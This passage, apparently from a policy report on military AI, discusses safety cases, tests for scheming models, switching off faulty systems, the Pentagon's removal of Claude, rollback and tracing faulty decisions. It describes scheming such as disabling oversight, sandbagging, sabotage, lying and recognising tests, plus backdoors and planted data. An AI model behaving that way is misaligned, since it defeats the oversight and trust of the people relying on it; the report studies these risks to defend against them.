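For such a model, the case should therefore identify the exact version and data sources it covers, and state which changes make it invalid. Replacing the language model would invalidate the accuracy results but not the evidence that staff get enough time to open original reports. To cover withdrawal as well as use, the case should set limits that somebody monitors after fielding, such as a maximum number of disagreements with a second model, and name the person who must suspend the system when it passes a limit.

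The method has failed before. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people preparing it assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway. If an AI system needed a new safety case every few weeks, the people writing it would be tempted to copy the last one and change the version number. A reviewer assigned to look for flaws in the argument helps, but a division with three of its ten posts filled would have difficulty finding one.

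### Tests for models that hide their aims

*Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security* (Pistillo and Stix, 2025) addresses the risk of a rogue model that conceals what it is doing, behaviour that researchers call scheming. Pistillo and Stix work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for such behaviour. They propose that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies check for at least eight kinds of scheming, including disabling oversight, deliberately doing badly in tests, sabotaging a task and lying about facts. They also propose testing the safeguards around the model by assuming it is misaligned and seeing whether it could get past them.

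Testing would begin in a controlled environment and move to realistic ones, first with unclassified information and few permissions, then with more at stake. A model that behaved suspiciously would go back to the controlled environment. The agencies would record the results they expected before testing, so that nobody could lower the standard after seeing a disappointing score. Until official guidance required such testing, the agencies could make production contracts conditional on passing it. The flexible type of agreement that the Pentagon signed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI in 2025 allows such terms.

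Pistillo and Stix concede that no known test can show that a model is reliable. They compare their tests to a background check, which can turn up reasons for distrust but can't prove that there are none. A model capable of scheming may also recognise the test, and they acknowledge that future models will plausibly be able to do so. Repeating the tests in realistic settings makes recognition harder, but a pass means little if most faulty models can still recognise them, as the earlier calculation showed.

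Sceptics can also point out that much of the evidence for scheming comes from artificial situations in which researchers gave a model a conflicting goal. Pistillo and Stix describe the evidence of scheming without such a goal as preliminary. A ministry with limited staff might prevent more harm by checking its databases, since outdated records have already led to deaths and no military case of a scheming model is known. Tests for scheming would not have caught the false entry for the Minab school, because no model had misbehaved.

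A further problem is deciding what counts as misalignment. Pistillo and Stix note that a model can follow its developer's published principles and still conflict with its military user, for instance by refusing an intelligence task. A refusal is visible, so the test is more useful against a model that appears to comply but does the task badly.

Giving a model few permissions at first would shorten faults that the tests miss. A model that can only summarise reports can do harm in fewer ways while its users learn how it fails, and they can remove it with less disruption.

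### The dispute over speed

NSPM-11 criticizes earlier governments for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors deployed their own. In this view, delay leads to avoidable deaths because better software could protect troops and help them avoid harming civilians. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The Pentagon's AI office stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary in 2025, when it moved under the research chief. Andrew Mapes, one of the office's leaders, argues in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move lets the office deliver faster, although some analysts had warned that it could sideline the office's work.

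Kane and Chaudhry agree with removing many of the old barriers. But they argue that users will lose trust in a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and that people in the field will then bypass it. They cite a test in which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 percent of short factual questions. That test dates from early 2025 and measured what models could recall without documents, so it is weak evidence of how often a current model errs when given the reports. They have more direct evidence that orders alone don't produce speed, since the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects.

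Senator Ruben Gallego told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he feared the Pentagon would rush policies into place without thinking through the consequences. In the experiments with users, people who never learned the right answers kept following an adviser that was always wrong, which complicates the claim that bad models lose trust. Users might therefore keep trusting an untested model when they shouldn't.

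A rough calculation shows what the dispute turns on. Suppose a new model would make 10 fewer mistakes a day than the old one, so a 30-day test costs 300 avoidable mistakes. Suppose a hidden fault would add 30 mistakes a day, and audits would notice it after 41 days, as in the earlier example. If the staff could stop using the model that same day, the fault would cause about 1,230 mistakes. A test that reliably found the fault would then be worth the delay only if the chance of a fault was above 24 percent:

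300 / 1,230 ≈ 0.24

If the staff needed another 180 days to stop relying on the model, the total would be 6,630 mistakes, and testing would be worthwhile once the chance of a fault reached 4.5 percent. A test that caught only half the faults would double both thresholds. The numbers are invented, and a mistaken strike matters far more than a mistaken fuel estimate, but the example shows that adopting a model quickly is safer when an armed force can also withdraw it quickly. The January strategy sets a deadline for adopting a new model, but the published text of NSPM-11 sets none for withdrawing a faulty one.

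### Authority to switch off

Armed forces already have a procedure for withdrawing equipment they no longer trust. An Osprey aircraft crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing eight people. A week later, the US military grounded all its Ospreys for three months, and the Navy used its older C-2 aircraft to supply its aircraft carriers in the meantime. The military didn't need a complete explanation of the crash to make this decision, and pilots in other units didn't have to find the fault themselves.

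Software that many commands share needs a similar arrangement, with authority to suspend it at two levels. An officer who suspects a false target can ignore it, and a commander can tell a staff to stop using the software, but neither step protects other commands that receive the same false data. Someone who can see all the users has to be able to suspend the faulty part everywhere. But if only that person can act, a request may take days to reach them. A sensible division would let each commander suspend the system locally at once and require them to report the reason to a central office, which could extend the suspension to other commands.

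The person who decides whether to withdraw the system also shouldn't be the one who needs the next day's target list. According to the CNN report described earlier, senior commanders bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the strike on Minab because they were in a hurry. If a limit were written down before the campaign, such as a maximum number of disagreements in one district, a commander who overrode it would at least have to record why.

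### Falling back on older methods

A commander will hesitate to switch a system off if nothing can replace it. Croxton reported that Maven has taken over the work of six to ten older systems. This makes some faults easier to find, because staff no longer have to compare records across as many programs. But suspending Maven could disable several functions at once, where previously each could fail separately. There is no public information on whether the military could restart the older systems. Even if it kept the software, the data feeds may have moved to Maven, and newer staff may never have used anything else.

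Staff numbers are probably a harder limit. In the exercises described earlier, about 20 people with Maven matched the output of a targeting cell that once had more than 2,000. If those 20 worked by the old methods at the old pace, they would do about 1 percent of the work. At the rate of the Iran campaign, that would be three or four targets a day instead of 340. A commander could accept this in a campaign of choice, but during an enemy offensive might keep using a system known to be faulty, and the fault would then last for months after its discovery.

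Suspending one part of the system is less drastic than withdrawing all of it. If the language model is at fault, staff can turn off its summaries and keep the shared map, the sensor feeds and the vision models. If a database is at fault, they can exclude it and mark the affected districts. This works only if the designers kept the parts separate and someone has practised running the system without each of them. Turning off the language model for a day without warning, as an exercise, would show which tasks staff can still do and would help maintain their older skills.

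### The removal of Claude

The Pentagon's attempt to remove Anthropic's models in 2026 is the best public evidence of how long the military takes to replace a model. The dispute was over limits on use. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage a system.

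Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 9 March it asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review the designation under a 2018 law on supply-chain security (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). In the other case, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked the wider ban on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court declined to suspend the designation it was reviewing (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). For the time being, defence contractors could not use Claude in work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, according to the trade site MeriTalk. A contractor that used Claude for all its customers therefore had to find and separate every Pentagon task.

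In her final ruling in August, Lin found that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). She left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude, which Popular AI considers the central distinction in the case (2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). The Pentagon kept its designation in place.

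On 25 September the appeals court voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority reasoned that the Pentagon had grounds to doubt it could rely on Claude in military operations, given the limits built into the model and the unresolved contract dispute. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and said it was considering further review. Lin's ruling in the other case remained in effect.

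The courts disagreed about whether an openly stated restriction can count as a supply-chain risk. A fault caused by sabotage can last much longer than one caused by a restriction. When a model refuses a task, staff see the problem at once and can give the task to another model, whereas a sabotaged model appears to have done the task. Lin wrote that the government had no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model.

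The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Anthropic's tools, from the end of February to early October, when it was reported to have stopped using them. It cleared the additional suppliers for its most secret networks after about two months and spent the other five moving the work. It overran the six months the president had allowed, even though it knew from the first day which product it wanted to remove, had his orders and could pay for a substitute.

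Seven months may overstate how long it would take to withdraw a dangerously faulty system, because nobody believed that Claude was giving false advice, and the military had good reason to keep using it during a war. With evidence of a backdoor, commanders could have switched it off the same day and worked without a language model. Now that eight suppliers have clearance, the next replacement should be faster. But a hidden fault could take longer to deal with if staff first had to work out which of several models was responsible, or if the fault was in data that all of them used.

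### Restoring a clean version

Going back to an earlier version is usually faster than bringing in a new product. In 2025, OpenAI restored the previous GPT-4o in about a day because it still had that version and knew when the problem had started. A military customer may not have the earlier version or know when the fault began. Commercial suppliers retire old models, so a contract would have to require them to keep each approved version ready to run.

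Staff then need to find the last good version. If they have a case on which the current model reliably fails, they can try it on the version halfway back through the archive. If that version also fails, the fault began there or earlier, and if it succeeds, the fault began later. Each test halves the number of candidates, so five tests are enough for 30 versions. If the fault is intermittent, staff have to repeat the test on each version. For an error that appears in one attempt out of five, they need 14 correct answers in a row to be 95 percent sure that a version doesn't have the fault.

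Archived data can help staff tell whether a fault lies in the model or in its source data. They can run today's model on last year's population register, and last year's model on today's register. If both models give the false answer with today's register but not with last year's, replacing the model would waste weeks and leave the fault in place.

If every version of the model has the fault, restoring an earlier version will not remove it. The TrojAI researchers consider complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, so the safer choice is a model from another supplier that was not trained on the faulty model's outputs.

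Restoring a database from a backup creates a different problem, because it discards genuine corrections. If a register receives 200 corrections a day and someone began planting false entries 90 days ago, a backup from before that date lacks about 18,000 corrections, nearly all genuine. Staff would have to re-enter them by source, starting with sources the intruder could not have reached. Restoring the backup alone would replace planted errors with outdated entries, which can be just as deadly.

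### Tracing decisions that used false outputs

Ending the fault doesn't correct the decisions that people already based on the system's faulty outputs. The American and NATO principles on traceability mainly concern how a system works and where its data came from. To trace decisions, staff also need a record that links each recommendation to the model version, database entries and reports behind it, and to every plan or order that used it.

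Without that record, they have to review everything. Suppose a fault had been present throughout the Iran campaign, which had 13,000 targets. At half an hour per target, 20 people working eight-hour days would need 41 days. If the record showed that only 2 percent of the targets relied on the corrupted source, the same team could finish in less than a day. It could also start with the targets not yet struck, where a correction can still save lives.

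The trace has to begin at the first spurious output rather than the first alarm, and often nobody knows when that output occurred. Investigations of long intrusions showed that many organisations delete their network logs after 90 days. An armed force that expects some faults to last longer should keep its decision records for several years, although a spy who obtained them would learn a great deal about how it chooses targets.

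False outputs also re-enter the system through its own records. If damage assessors confirmed a false target because an image showed a collapsed building, the entry may now be a correct answer in the known-answer tests or a training example for the next model. Staff have to remove those entries too before they test a replacement, or a model that correctly rejects the target will be scored as wrong.
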